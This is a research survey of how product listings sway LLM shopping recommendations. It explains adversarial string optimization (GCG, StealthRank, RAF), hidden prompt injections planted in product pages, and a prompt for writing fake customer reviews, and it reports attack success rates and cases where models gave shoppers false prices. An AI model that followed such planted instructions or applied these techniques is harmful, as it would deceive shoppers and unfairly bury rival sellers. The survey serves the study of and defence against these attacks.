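# How Product Text Sways Language-Model Recommendations: The Experimental Evidence

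## How a language model turns seller text into a recommendation

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of software behind ChatGPT, now help people shop. A shopper describes a need in ordinary words, and the system answers with a short list of products, often with a reason for each. Some systems can also place the order. To produce the list, the model reads text about the products, most of it written by sellers. A seller can therefore change what the model recommends by rewording a product description, without changing the product. Editing one's own content so that a language model shows or ranks it more prominently is usually called generative engine optimization (GEO). It is a newer counterpart to search engine optimization (SEO), which aims to move web pages up a list of links.

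More than 300 million customers used Amazon's shopping assistant in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, many of whom use it to research and compare products.

A *listing* is the text a language model reads about one product. An *LLM ranker* is a language model that reads several listings and orders them from most to least recommended.

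### From the query to the purchase

When a shopper asks for a blender, a language model can't read every product on sale, so a search system first picks out candidates. Shopify, whose software runs online stores for millions of merchants, does this over a catalog of billions of products. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026) describes a combination of methods. Keyword matching looks for the query's words in the product text. It works well for brand names and model numbers but fails when buyer and seller use different words for the same thing. Embedding search turns the query and every product into lists of numbers and fetches the products whose numbers are close to the query's. The newest component is a language model that generates short codes, each standing for one product or a few similar ones. A further ranking step sorts the candidates.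 Factors other than wording also matter. When several products share a code, Shopify's search picks the eligible one with the best quality score, which combines ratings, popularity, the brand's prevalence and the shop's sales.

Next, the system puts the candidates' listings into one prompt. Shops rarely publish their prompts, but *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared 15 ways of manipulating rankings, gives a fair idea of what one looks like. Its prompt starts with the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, which tell the model to act as a recommendation assistant. The shopper's request follows, then a numbered list of products with a name and description for each. The prompt ends with an instruction to rank all the products from best to worst and a warning that the user will probably choose the first.

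The model then writes its answer, and the order in which it names the products is the ranking. Some systems ask for only part of the ranking. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), for example, gave the model about ten listings and asked for the best five, with a justification for each.

What happens after the recommendation depends on the service. Often the shopper reads the answer and decides. OpenAI says that shoppers who find a Shopify merchant's product in ChatGPT complete the purchase in that merchant's store. Amazon's assistant, renamed from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, can buy an item for a Prime member once the price falls to a set level. The member then has 24 hours to cancel. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, lets software agents pay once the user approves, at first only for US subscribers to the Pro plan. As software handles more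 of the purchase, fewer people look at the second-ranked product, so ranking first becomes more valuable.

### Which text belongs to the seller

Sellers control their product's title, description, price and web page. OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, the format in which merchants send product data to ChatGPT, has nine required fields for basic product data and recommended limits of 150 characters for the title and 5,000 for the description. OpenAI asks for a factual description, but 5,000 characters is several hundred words, which leaves room for other material. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's shopping research feature also reads product pages directly, so text on the merchant's website can reach the model too.

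The shopper supplies the query and the stored preferences that ChatGPT may take into account. The platform writes the system prompt and decides the order of the list, and rivals write their own listings. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated listings, likewise assumes that the attacker can rewrite or extend one listing and change nothing else. Most experiments also alter only one listing, and the product it describes is the *target*.

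The line between reviews and seller text is less clear. Amazon draws on customer reviews, community questions and answers, and publications such as *The New York Times*, none of which the seller is supposed to write. ChatGPT's product feed has no place for individual reviews, but merchants may submit a review count and an average star rating. ChatGPT also summarizes reviews from public websites, and OpenAI warns in *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* that it does not verify them. It is also technically possible for a seller to put text that looks like a review in the product description. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) includes a prompt for this, which instructs a language model to write a short customer review praising the target product, in the past tense, as if it had bought the product and compared it with the alternatives.

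However, ChatGPT sometimes generates simplified titles and descriptions to make results easier to read. OpenAI does not specify whether the model chooses products from the seller's original wording or the simplified version, and the difference could matter a lot to a seller trying to sway the choice.

### Why instructions and descriptions can both steer the model

A person looking at the blender prompt would see a platform's orders, a customer's request and ten advertisements. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability of each new token depends on everything before it. If *x* is the prompt and *y* the answer, then

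p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every token of every listing is part of *x*, so any text in a listing, even gibberish, can raise or lower the chance that the model names a given blender first.

Special markers separate the system prompt from the user's message, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight, but this training does not reliably stop a model from following instructions elsewhere. A well-built database takes commands and data through separate channels, so a customer who registers under the name "delete all records" does no damage. A language model has no such separation, and Nimase and colleagues put the listings inside the user's message, beside the shopper's request. A sentence in a listing that tells the model to put this blender first may therefore affect the model much as if the shopper or the platform had written it. Such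 a sentence is a *hidden instruction*, a form of what Kai Greshake and colleagues described in 2023 as indirect prompt injection, in which a third party changes what a model does by planting text in material the model will read.

Removing every instruction from product listings would not stop sellers from influencing recommendations, because the model has to respond to descriptions to do its job. A powerful motor, for example, is a good reason to rank a blender higher. Nimase and colleagues print several altered versions of a listing for a Tefal blender, whose original description mentions a 1200-watt motor and 30% faster blending. One keeps those specifications and calls the blender "the ultimate choice" for demanding families. Another adds that the motor "outshines the competition". A third, produced by an algorithm, is mostly garbled and ends with an instruction to "promote this blender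 at the top of recommendation". A perfect instruction filter would catch the third version but pass the first two, and a platform that banned those too would prohibit a fair amount of ordinary advertising.

### What the seller can see of the model

How a seller does this depends on their access to the model, which researchers divide into three levels. With *white-box* access, the seller has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and can calculate which changes to the text would raise the target's rank. With *black-box* access, the seller can only submit text and look at the result. A seller with *no access* never interacts with the model and relies on general advice about which text such models rank highly.

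Hardly any seller has white-box access to a large commercial assistant. Amazon says the models behind its assistant include Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model, none of which outsiders can download. A seller can still optimize text on an open model and hope that it also works on the commercial assistant. But even a platform that starts from an open model usually changes it. Shopify built the retrieval model described above on LFM2-2.6B, whose weights anyone can download, but Kangaspunta and colleagues then trained it on about 105 billion tokens of catalog, search and purchase data, so the deployed model differs from the one a seller can download.

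Anyone who can open the assistant and ask for a blender has black-box access, but it is less useful in practice than in the laboratory. In the black-box search that Nimase and colleagues tested, one language model proposed additions to the listing, and the program tried each one in a complete list of products and recorded the resulting rank. This took an average of 74 runs of the ranker per target. A merchant cannot supply the list of products inside ChatGPT's shopping system. The merchant has to publish the new description, wait for the system to pick it up, and then ask for a recommendation, which may also reflect the account's stored preferences. A merchant can get closer by calling the same model through its programming interface and building a mock shop with copies of rivals' listings, but the platform's own prompt will still be missing. University of Illinois' *How to Test Whether Your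 Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations* describes a test of this general kind, in which sellers keep the competing products fixed, change one type of content at a time, and repeat each query on several models because the answers vary.

Every seller can start without access to the ranker. A shop owner needs to know nothing about it to pay a copywriter for a more authoritative description or ask a chatbot to write one.

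Access to a ranker's weights and access to its prompt are separate advantages. The white-box methods in *GEO-BENCH* had the ranker's weights but not the prompt used for scoring, while the black-box search tested its texts with that prompt. Any comparison between white-box and black-box methods therefore has to account for access to the prompt as well as the weights.

### How researchers measure the effect

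The simplest measure is the number of places the target gains, its rank before the edit minus its rank after. A gain of two places means more in a list of five than in a list of fifty, so Nimase and colleagues divide by the most places that a product could possibly gain. With *L* products in the list, the *normalized rank gain* (NRG) is

NRG = (rank before − rank after) / (L − 1)

A blender that moves from 8th to 3rd in a list of 10 gains 5 places, and the largest possible gain in that list is 9, so its NRG is 5/9, or 0.56. In a list of 8, the same gain would give 5/7, or 0.71. Moving from last to first gives 1, staying in place gives 0, and falling gives a negative number.

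Average NRG values look small because *GEO-BENCH* uses every product in a list as the target in turn, including those that already rank near the top and have little left to gain. Even a method that always moved the target to first place would average only 0.5, the mean of (r − 1)/(L − 1) over all starting ranks r from 1 to L. An average of 0.18 is thus over a third of the attainable maximum.

NRG also gives every place the same weight, although the top places matter more to shoppers. Moving from 3rd to 1st scores only 2/9, or 0.22, which is less than moving from 8th to 3rd, but it may sell far more blenders. Many studies therefore count how often the target comes first (the *first-place rate*) or among the first three recommendations (the *top-three rate*). These rates need a baseline. In *GEO-BENCH*, 9% of targets ranked first before any edits, so a first-place rate of 15% after an edit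 is a modest result. For the same reason, the University of Illinois guide tells sellers to report the difference between the rates with and without the change.

List order can also distort the measurement. Language models favor some positions in a list regardless of which product is there, and Puerto and colleagues found that a document's place in the model's context mattered more than any of the rewriting methods they tested. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of seller influence on AI shoppers, also lists option order and irrelevant details of wording among the things that can distort a measured preference. If the target was eighth in the prompt before the edit and first afterwards, nobody could tell whether the new wording or the new position had helped. Keeping the order fixed avoids that problem, but a target that is always in a favored position may have no room to improve, and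 a good edit may look useless if the target is always in a neglected one. Nimase and colleagues therefore shuffle each list into ten random orders, use the same ten before and after the edit, and take the target's median rank. If the model leaves the target out of its answer, they count it as one place below last. Shuffling measures the text's average effect across positions, which may differ from its effect in the position a platform gives a real listing.

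Nearly all of these experiments also start after retrieval. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) defines its task as changing the order of candidates that a search system has already returned, *SCI-Defense* does the same with lists of mostly ten, and Nimase and colleagues did not test a first-stage retriever at all. There are decent reasons for this. Commercial retrieval systems are private and enormous, and a before-and-after comparison needs the target in the list both times. But the results are then conditional on a step that many products never pass:

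P(recommended) = P(retrieved) × P(recommended | retrieved)

Suppose the search system retrieves a blender for one in five blender queries, and a new description raises how often the model ranks it first when it is retrieved from 10% to 30%. Across all blender queries, it would rank first 6% of the time instead of 2%, if it were still retrieved equally often. But the new description could also make the blender easier or harder to retrieve, because keyword and embedding search use the same product text.

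Sellers have five main ways to sway the model once it is reading their listing. These can overlap (a tuned sales pitch can also be false), and the access column shows the minimum access each one requires.

| Way to sway the model | What the seller puts in the blender's listing | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized string | A sequence of tokens, often unreadable, that an algorithm has found to raise the rank | White-box, at least to a similar model |
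| Hidden instruction | A sentence that tells the model to recommend this blender | None |
| Persuasive text tuned by querying | Sales copy that the seller revises after seeing how the model ranks it | Black-box |
| Ordinary rewriting | The same product described with more authority, statistics or quotations | None |
| False or selective claims | An invented test result, or silence about a known defect | None |

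## Machine-optimized strings added to product descriptions

The first research on optimized strings for product rankings was Kumar and Lakkaraju's *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024). They put listings for ten fictitious coffee machines into a prompt for Llama-2, an open model from Meta. Each listing gave the machine's name, description, price, customer rating, capacity and ideal buyer. The system prompt instructed the model to return a numbered list ranked to suit the shopper, who asked for an affordable machine. Kumar and Lakkaraju then added a string, which they called a strategic text sequence, to one field of the target product's listing. They had access to the model's weights and the entire prompt, including rivals' listings.

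### How the search works

The answer to such a prompt usually starts with "1." and a product name. The researchers therefore looked for a string that makes "1. [target]" as probable an opening as possible. If *s* is the string, *x(s)* the prompt containing it and *z* the desired opening, the quantity to minimize is

L(s) = −log p(z | x(s))

The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the desired opening. It is 6.9 when that probability is 1 in 1,000 and 0.7 when it is 50%. The loss doesn't measure what the string means, and the search usually produces gibberish.

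A string of 30 tokens, with Llama-2's 32,000 tokens to choose from at each position, has nearly a million possible one-token changes. Testing them all would take nearly a million runs of the model. Kumar and Lakkaraju instead used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to get past models' safety training. It starts from a row of asterisks and repeats four steps:

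1. Run the model on the prompt and calculate the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much each possible swap of one token would raise or lower it.
2. For each position in the string, shortlist the tokens with the largest estimated reduction.
3. Pick some swaps at random from the shortlists and run the model on each one to get its actual loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss.

GCG has to test candidate strings on the model because a gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing a whole token is a larger one. In *StealthRank*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran GCG as a comparison for their own method. For GCG, they shortlisted 256 tokens for each of 30 positions and tested 20 strings per iteration.

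ColdBrew Master, at $199, was a poor match for the query, and Llama-2 almost never recommended it. After 100 iterations of optimizing the added string with GCG, the product ranked first. Kumar and Lakkaraju ran 2,000 iterations in total and evaluated the model 200 times with and without the string. With the string, ColdBrew Master came first in most answers. In one answer printed in the paper, Llama-2 put it ahead of a $59 machine, called both "relatively inexpensive", and left out a $29 French press.

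A shopper on a budget might still not buy a $199 machine, so the researchers also tested QuickBrew Express, which cost $89 and usually ranked second. Its rank fell for a few iterations, then rose to first and stayed there. In the 200 evaluations, it usually ranked first with the string and never without it. This result is probably the more valuable one for a seller, because the product was already a plausible purchase.

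### What happened when the products changed places

These tests listed the products in the same order every time, which a real shopping system might not do. Kumar and Lakkaraju therefore repeated the 200 evaluations with a new random order each time, running the model with and without the string. ColdBrew Master ranked higher with the string in about 40% of evaluations, the same in about 60%, and lower in very few. QuickBrew Express fell about as often as it rose, so the string gave it no net benefit.

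The two results may differ less than they appear to. Llama-2 rarely listed ColdBrew Master, so a string that disrupted the ranking at random could hardly lower the product's position but could raise it. QuickBrew Express usually ranked second, so it could rise only one place but fall many. QuickBrew Express is therefore the better test of whether the string still worked, and the string failed that test.

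The repair was to shuffle during the search as well. At each iteration GCG received the products in a new random order, so over many iterations it reduced the average loss across orders:

L_avg(s) = average over orders π of −log p(z | x_π(s))

A swap that helps only when the target follows a particular rival is unlikely to survive many shuffles. With strings made this way, both products rose much more often and seldom fell. But shuffling changed only the order of the listings, and the model, query, system prompt and nine rival listings were the same in the search and the test.

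### StealthRank's three-part objective

A person who saw one of these strings on a product page would notice it, and so could simple software. *Perplexity* measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Tang and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 2,400 for GCG strings made on Llama-3.1-8B and over 140,000 for those made on Vicuna-7B, which a platform could easily filter out. Their own method, StealthRank, minimizes three quantities at once:

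E = 50 × E_rank + E_fluency + 5 × E_banned

E_rank is the loss that Kumar and Lakkaraju used. E_fluency is small when the model assigns each token a high probability given the tokens before it. E_banned penalizes words and phrases that a keyword filter might catch, such as "rank", "recommend" and "top choice".

StealthRank gives every token in the vocabulary a score at each position, rather than swapping tokens. It then adjusts the scores using Langevin dynamics, moving them all slightly at each step in the direction that lowers E and adding random noise to keep the search from getting stuck. The noise shrinks over 2,000 iterations, after which StealthRank takes the highest-scoring token at each position. The starting scores come from the model's continuation of the product description plus a request for help writing a prompt that ranks the product first. Parts of that request seem to survive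 in some finished strings. StealthRank also produced the garbled blender listing described earlier, which ended with an instruction to promote the blender.

Tang and colleagues tested StealthRank on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In lists of ten coffee machines, ten cameras and ten books, the target product's average rank was between 1.46 and 2.50, depending on the model, compared with 3.50 to 5.80 for GCG strings. The target's average rank with StealthRank was 1.87 to 2.39 in a second set of products, with eight per list. In 183 side-by-side comparisons, people mostly found StealthRank's text more fluent, more persuasive and less manipulative than GCG's.

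StealthRank's strings are more fluent than gibberish, but their perplexity in the lists of ten was still 51 to 110, and many of the printed examples are broken English. On Llama-3.1-8B, 43% of the final strings still contained a banned word. Such words evidently help raise a product's rank. When the researchers removed the penalty for them and gave fluency a high weight, 88% of the strings that reached first place in a coffee-machine test contained one, compared with 6% under the full objective. Optimizing text for both fluency and rank thus tends to produce text about ranking and recommending.

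The strings are also fragile. In one case, changing one token in a nonsensical phrase about a grinder took a coffee machine from first place to no mention. StealthRank works on five strings at a time and keeps whichever ranks best. Because such small changes can alter the ranking this much, some of the strings it kept probably ranked well by chance.

A successful string can also lead the model to give the shopper false information about rival products. When one string described the $129 BrewMaster Classic as more budget efficient, Llama-3.1-8B ranked it first in a list that was supposedly in order of price. The response gave three cheaper machines false prices above $129, including $149 for a $29 French press.

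### RAF's choice of one token at a time

StealthRank's use of scores creates a problem when it produces the final string. If two tokens at one position are weighted 51% to 49%, the search optimizes a blend of the two, but the finished string contains only one. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* reports a StealthRank run in which a novel ranked 7th at the start, 1st at iteration 299 and 9th at iteration 999, even though the loss on the blended version kept falling.

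The paper's own method, Rank Anything First (RAF), avoids the blend by choosing actual tokens one by one from left to right. At each position it scores the whole vocabulary, using both the gradient of the ranking loss and each token's probability given the text so far, and shortlists 512 tokens. It then calculates the exact losses for each of those and combines them:

L = 40 × L_rank + w × L_read, where w = 2 × (H_max − H) / H_max

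L_read is low for tokens that are likely to come next. *H* is the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and *H_max* is the entropy if every token were equally likely. After the word "stainless", for example, the next word is almost certainly "steel", so *H* is near 0, *w* is near 2, and an unlikely word is penalized heavily. At the start of a sentence, many words are plausible, so *w* is smaller and the ranking loss counts for more. RAF draws a token at random from the shortlist, favoring those with a low L, and repeats this until its choice settles, then moves to the next position.

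*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* compares all three methods on the same coffee machines, cameras and books, with 30-token strings, shuffled lists and ten random seeds. The table shows its results beside those Tang and colleagues reported. The numbers are average ranks in lists of ten, so lower is better.

| Model | GCG string, *StealthRank* test | StealthRank, *StealthRank* test | GCG string, RAF test | StealthRank, RAF test | RAF, RAF test |
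|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.50 | 1.46 | 6.46 | 6.41 | 3.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.40 | 1.46 | 5.68 | 5.60 | 3.18 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.50 | 2.10 | 6.38 | 5.96 | 3.84 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.80 | 2.50 | 6.42 | 4.67 | 3.91 |

Each of the ten products served as the target in turn, so the average rank without any string should be 5.5. RAF improved on that for all four models, though by much less than StealthRank had in its own test. The GCG strings did worse than 5.5 on every model, which would mean that they harmed the products they were supposed to promote, if 5.5 is the right baseline. But 5.5 is calculated rather than measured, and it may be too low. Some examples in the paper show a rank of 11 in a list of ten, presumably for products that the model left out. If a model named only five products and the rest counted as 11th, the average without any string would be 7.

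It isn't clear why StealthRank's result worsened from 1.46 to 6.41 on the same model and products. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* attributes the change to list position, saying that earlier tests always put the target last. But Tang and colleagues describe a final test with the target at a random position, and Kumar and Lakkaraju also shuffled their lists. Xiyang Hu is an author of both the StealthRank and RAF papers, so the retest did not come from a hostile rival. RAF's lead is also uncertain, because Nimase and colleagues later found that all three kinds of string produced little gain in a shared test.

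In the RAF experiments, adding a readability term to the objective improved the ranking as well as the prose. On Llama-3.1-8B, the target's average rank was 3.69 with both the ranking and readability terms, and 5.01 with the ranking term alone. Without the readability term, the shortlist changed so much between rounds that the search had trouble converging. With the readability term alone, the average rank was 5.81, so adding fluent text was not enough by itself.

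RAF's strings look much more like ordinary product copy than StealthRank's do, but its objective does not reward truthful claims. The string for the novel *The Lost Expedition* includes the claim that the book won a Pulitzer Prize. StealthRank can also invent facts. One of its strings described an espresso machine as having a 15-bar pump, which the original listing had not mentioned, and the model repeated the figure in its answer.

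RAF sometimes produces a fluent but bland string that doesn't change the product's rank. This happens when the model assigns very high probability to one continuation of the description, so the readability term outweighs the ranking term. In other cases, the ranking term pushes the strings for different products toward the same stock phrases, such as "stainless steel body", and a platform could detect the repetition across its catalog.

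RAF also did poorly on a large commercial model. Strings it optimized on Llama-3.1-8B for the ten cameras gave an average rank of 3.37 on Llama but 5.76 on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* therefore does not claim that RAF reliably manipulates closed models.

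## Instructions to the model hidden in product pages

A seller who cannot calculate an optimized string can instead hide an instruction to the model in a product page. The instruction can be as short as one plain sentence, and the seller can reuse it on every page of the shop.

### How the text reaches the model

A web page holds more text than its visitors see. The code behind a blender's page may include programmers' comments, descriptions of the photos for blind shoppers, summaries for search engines, and sentences in white type on a white background. Before an assistant's model reads the page, software converts this code into text. A simple converter strips out the formatting and keeps the words, so the white sentence looks like any other part of the description, with no sign that shoppers can't see it.

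Some site owners already put instructions to language models in their pages. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for about 4,000 typical phrases, added results from two services that scan internet servers, and reviewed the matches. They found 15,387 instructions, about 87% of them invisible to visitors, on 11,722 pages. The most common purpose was to make automated readers produce garbage, and many other instructions told AI systems not to reuse the content. 1,040 promoted content or a product, and those came from 35 sites. The search could miss unfamiliar wording and languages other than English, so the true number is probably higher, but selling this way was still rare in late 2025.

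Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such instructions work. They asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages, each in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received plain text, but in only 1.1% when they received the page's code. The code shows which passages are invisible, which probably makes them look suspicious. The code is also much longer than the text, and the models failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% of the code trials. These failures explain only a small part of the gap, because excluding them raises the 1.1% to only about 1.4%.

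Across all formats, small open models followed the instruction in 4.2% of trials and closed commercial models in 0.6%. In six trials, the model warned about the planted text but still followed it. The trials used a summarizing task and included instructions of every kind, so these figures give only a rough idea of what would happen in a shop.

### Replacing the task or the criterion

An instruction is meant to determine the model's choice in advance, whereas a persuasive listing gives the model reasons to prefer a product. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. The first replaces the task, so that the model reports which text contains a certain marker instead of judging relevance. The second keeps the task but changes the criterion, so that the text with the marker counts as the most relevant regardless of its content.

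Text that replaces the task has to specify an answer in the form the platform requires, such as a single letter or a complete list, and a seller who has never seen the platform's prompt may not know that form. Text that changes the criterion doesn't have to specify a form, so it suits almost any ranking prompt.

Instructing the model and hiding the text are separate choices. A seller can print an instruction in full view, or hide an ordinary sales claim in the page's code. The most informative experiments therefore change only one choice at a time, and a few experiments now do this.

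### Tests on live search engines

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) ran the best-known experiments on commercial systems, reported in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They published 50 pages for invented cameras, books and news outlets on their own website, then questioned two live search engines, Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. One camera's page contained an instruction in tiny white type, formatted like a system message, for the model to mention only that camera and not reveal the message.

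In one test, Bing chose among invented cameras. Without an instruction, it recommended both camera A and the comparable camera B every time. With an instruction on A's page, it recommended A 2.5 times as often as B. Because A was already recommended every time, the instruction must have helped it by reducing how often Bing recommended B, to 40% of the time or less.

A harder test put invented cameras up against real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. These are the recommendation rates on Bing:

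| Camera | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 34.0% | 59.4% |
| Real | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Bing thus came to recommend a camera that does not exist about as often as famous brands. It may recommend several cameras in one answer, so the rates can add up to more than 100%, and the invented camera could gain without the real ones losing. But it isn't certain that the real ones lost nothing, because an earlier version of the paper (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) gives only one figure for them, and the two identical numbers in the final version may be a single measurement reported twice.

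Explicit instructions worked best on the search engines, although greeting the model by name and praising the product was enough in some cases. Planted text also worked better when it repeated the words of the shopper's request. The attacker's camera was then the only one in the answer 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% otherwise. All these gains occurred when only one seller planted text, and recommendations fell overall when several did.

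#### Text on somebody else's page

An instruction can also promote a product from a separate page. Nestaas and colleagues created several fictional news sites, including one called the *Nachmittag Post*, and put an instruction on another page telling the model to promote that newspaper and leave out the others. They counted a success only if Bing cited no other news site. This happened in at most 25% of trials, while instructions on a product's own page succeeded in 95% to 100%. The comparison is a little unfair because the tests on product pages counted any recommendation of the product, which is easier to get than a response that leaves out every rival. Instructions on a separate page succeeded more often on Perplexity than on Bing.

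The method worked best when the page with the instruction was the last one Bing read. Sellers normally want their pages at the top of the search results, but an instruction could be more useful on a page that few people would click on. The instruction would also be hard to trace, because Bing's answer did not mention the page containing it in 80% of the successful trials. The experiment used newspapers, but the method does not require them, and a seller could presumably use it to promote a blender or to keep a competing one out of the answer.

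#### How far the results carry over

The biggest weakness of these experiments is the wording of the queries. The dummy pages ranked too low to appear in an ordinary search, so the researchers told the search engine to look on their own domain. Nestaas and colleagues print a sample query for the test against real brands in the earlier version of their paper. In it, the user names every camera and adds the researchers' domain after each invented one, which hardly any shopper would do. The results therefore apply to a page that has already reached the model, and getting it there takes conventional search engine optimization.

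In a further test, the researchers added a footnote to their laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about their work. This page and the laboratory's main website already ranked among the top five results in a search for the laboratory's web address. The researchers then asked about the laboratory without directing the search engine to GitHub. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim. Bing and Perplexity often failed to cite the main website, although it was the top result in a conventional search. Planted text can therefore work even when the query doesn't point to the page containing it, at least when few other pages compete.

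The systems are also old. Perplexity was running Claude 3 Opus in some of the tests, and Microsoft changed Bing after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024. Nestaas and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can repeat the experiments exactly. They used simple techniques from the literature and did not look for the strongest possible text, so the figures are not an upper limit even for 2024.

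The same weakness affects how models choose tools. In the plugin systems of 2024, models chose which outside services to call using descriptions the services supplied. A manipulated description made a news plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be selected as its competitors. Wildly exaggerated claims had this kind of effect, but mild praise did not. *MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) later reported a stronger effect from a smaller change in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. In most settings, adding a superlative to a tool's name or description was enough to get it chosen in every trial.

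### Near-total success in ranking experiments

Outsiders can't see most of what a search engine does besides ranking. Qian and colleagues tested the ranking step alone, using passages from web pages rather than product listings. They gave a model a query with two or four passages, planted an instruction in a passage the model had not chosen, and ran the query again.

With GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, text that changed the criterion brought the passage to the top in more than 99.7% of trials, whether the model compared two passages, picked the best of four or put all four in order. Text that replaced the task succeeded in 97% to 98% of trials when the model chose one passage, but in only 58% to 59% when it ordered the whole list. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, was less vulnerable in several settings. When it ordered the whole list, the criterion-changing text succeeded only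 29% of the time. Qian and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the experiments and got similar results in most settings. They also found that a mistake in one of the original texts had caused invalid answers. Correcting it lowered the success rate for GPT-4.1-mini from 59% to 40%.

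They also tested more sizes of model, and the link between size and vulnerability was clearest in Google's Gemma 3 family. With the instruction at the end of the passage, the attack's success rate never exceeded 18% on the version with 1 billion parameters, but it was above 90% in five of six settings on the version with 27 billion. This is probably because a good ranker has to follow instructions well, which also makes it more likely to follow planted ones. Size isn't the only factor, however, because the smallest Qwen3 model followed the planted text almost every time when it had to choose between two passages and that text replaced the task.

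The small Gemma's resistance to the instruction means little, because the model ranked documents poorly even without an attack. Yin and colleagues measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the most relevant documents are near the top. Before any attack, the model scored 0.23, while a plain keyword search scored 0.51.

Flan-T5, an older family of models, is a more interesting exception because planted instructions succeeded only about 3% of the time and the 3-billion-parameter version ranked well, with a score of 0.69. Flan-T5 has an encoder-decoder design, in which one part reads the whole input in both directions before another part starts to write, while GPT-style models read from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that this design makes Flan-T5 more robust, but they did not isolate the cause. Flan-T5 may just be less responsive to instructions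 in general, since it also failed to return a valid list when asked to order all the passages.

Longer listings may offer some protection. The hidden instructions worked best on a dataset whose texts averaged 50 words and less well on one that averaged 292, perhaps because an instruction stands out less in a longer text. However, they worked even less well on texts averaging 214 words. When models ranked 100 documents and every irrelevant one carried an instruction, Llama-3.3-70B's quality score fell from 0.73 to as low as 0.07, far below what the platform would have scored without a language model.

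### Resistance in newer models

Search agents from 2026 gave almost the opposite result. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology, with no limit on searches. The researchers saved real Google results and replaced the top one with a page that looked harmless to a person but contained hidden text in its code. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's final answer recommended the attacker's brand.

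One version of the hidden text instructed the agent to recommend the brand. The other gave supposed evidence in the brand's favor, written in the third person. The visible page and the hiding places were the same in both.

| Models | Success with hidden instructions | Success with hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Grok-4.3, Kimi-K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 0% |
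| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus | 0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.3% | 18.2% |

Each 2.3% is one success in 44 trials. Having no successes in 44 trials doesn't rule out a true rate of a few percent for any one model, but eleven models had no successes in a combined 484 trials. Hidden instructions worked 0.3% of the time on average. On Gemini-3-Flash, the model most open to manipulation, rewriting the instruction as a claim raised the number of successes from one to eight.

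It is hard to say how much of the difference between this 0.3% and the near-total success on GPT-4.1-mini comes from better models, because the tasks were very different and no experiment gave the same instruction to the same model in both settings. Qian and colleagues put the passages directly into a ranking prompt, and their planted text referred to the exact decision the model was making. The search agents got the text from a search tool, alongside up to nine genuine results, and the attack succeeded only if they endorsed an unfamiliar brand. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write the planted text, and a determined attacker might do better. A shop that pastes listings into a ranking prompt, as Nimase and colleagues did, therefore shouldn't assume it will get the search agents' near-zero rate.

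In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) collected real web pages for requests such as the top five restaurants in a city, edited one page, and returned the whole set to the model as search results in a fixed order. The attacker had more chances in this study, because another model could revise the edit up to 20 times after seeing the resulting rank. The numbers below are normalized rank gains based on the best rank in those attempts, so they make the attack look more effective than averages like those in *GEO-BENCH* would.

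| Text in the visible part of the page | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| Claim about the ranking | 1.000 | 0.917 |

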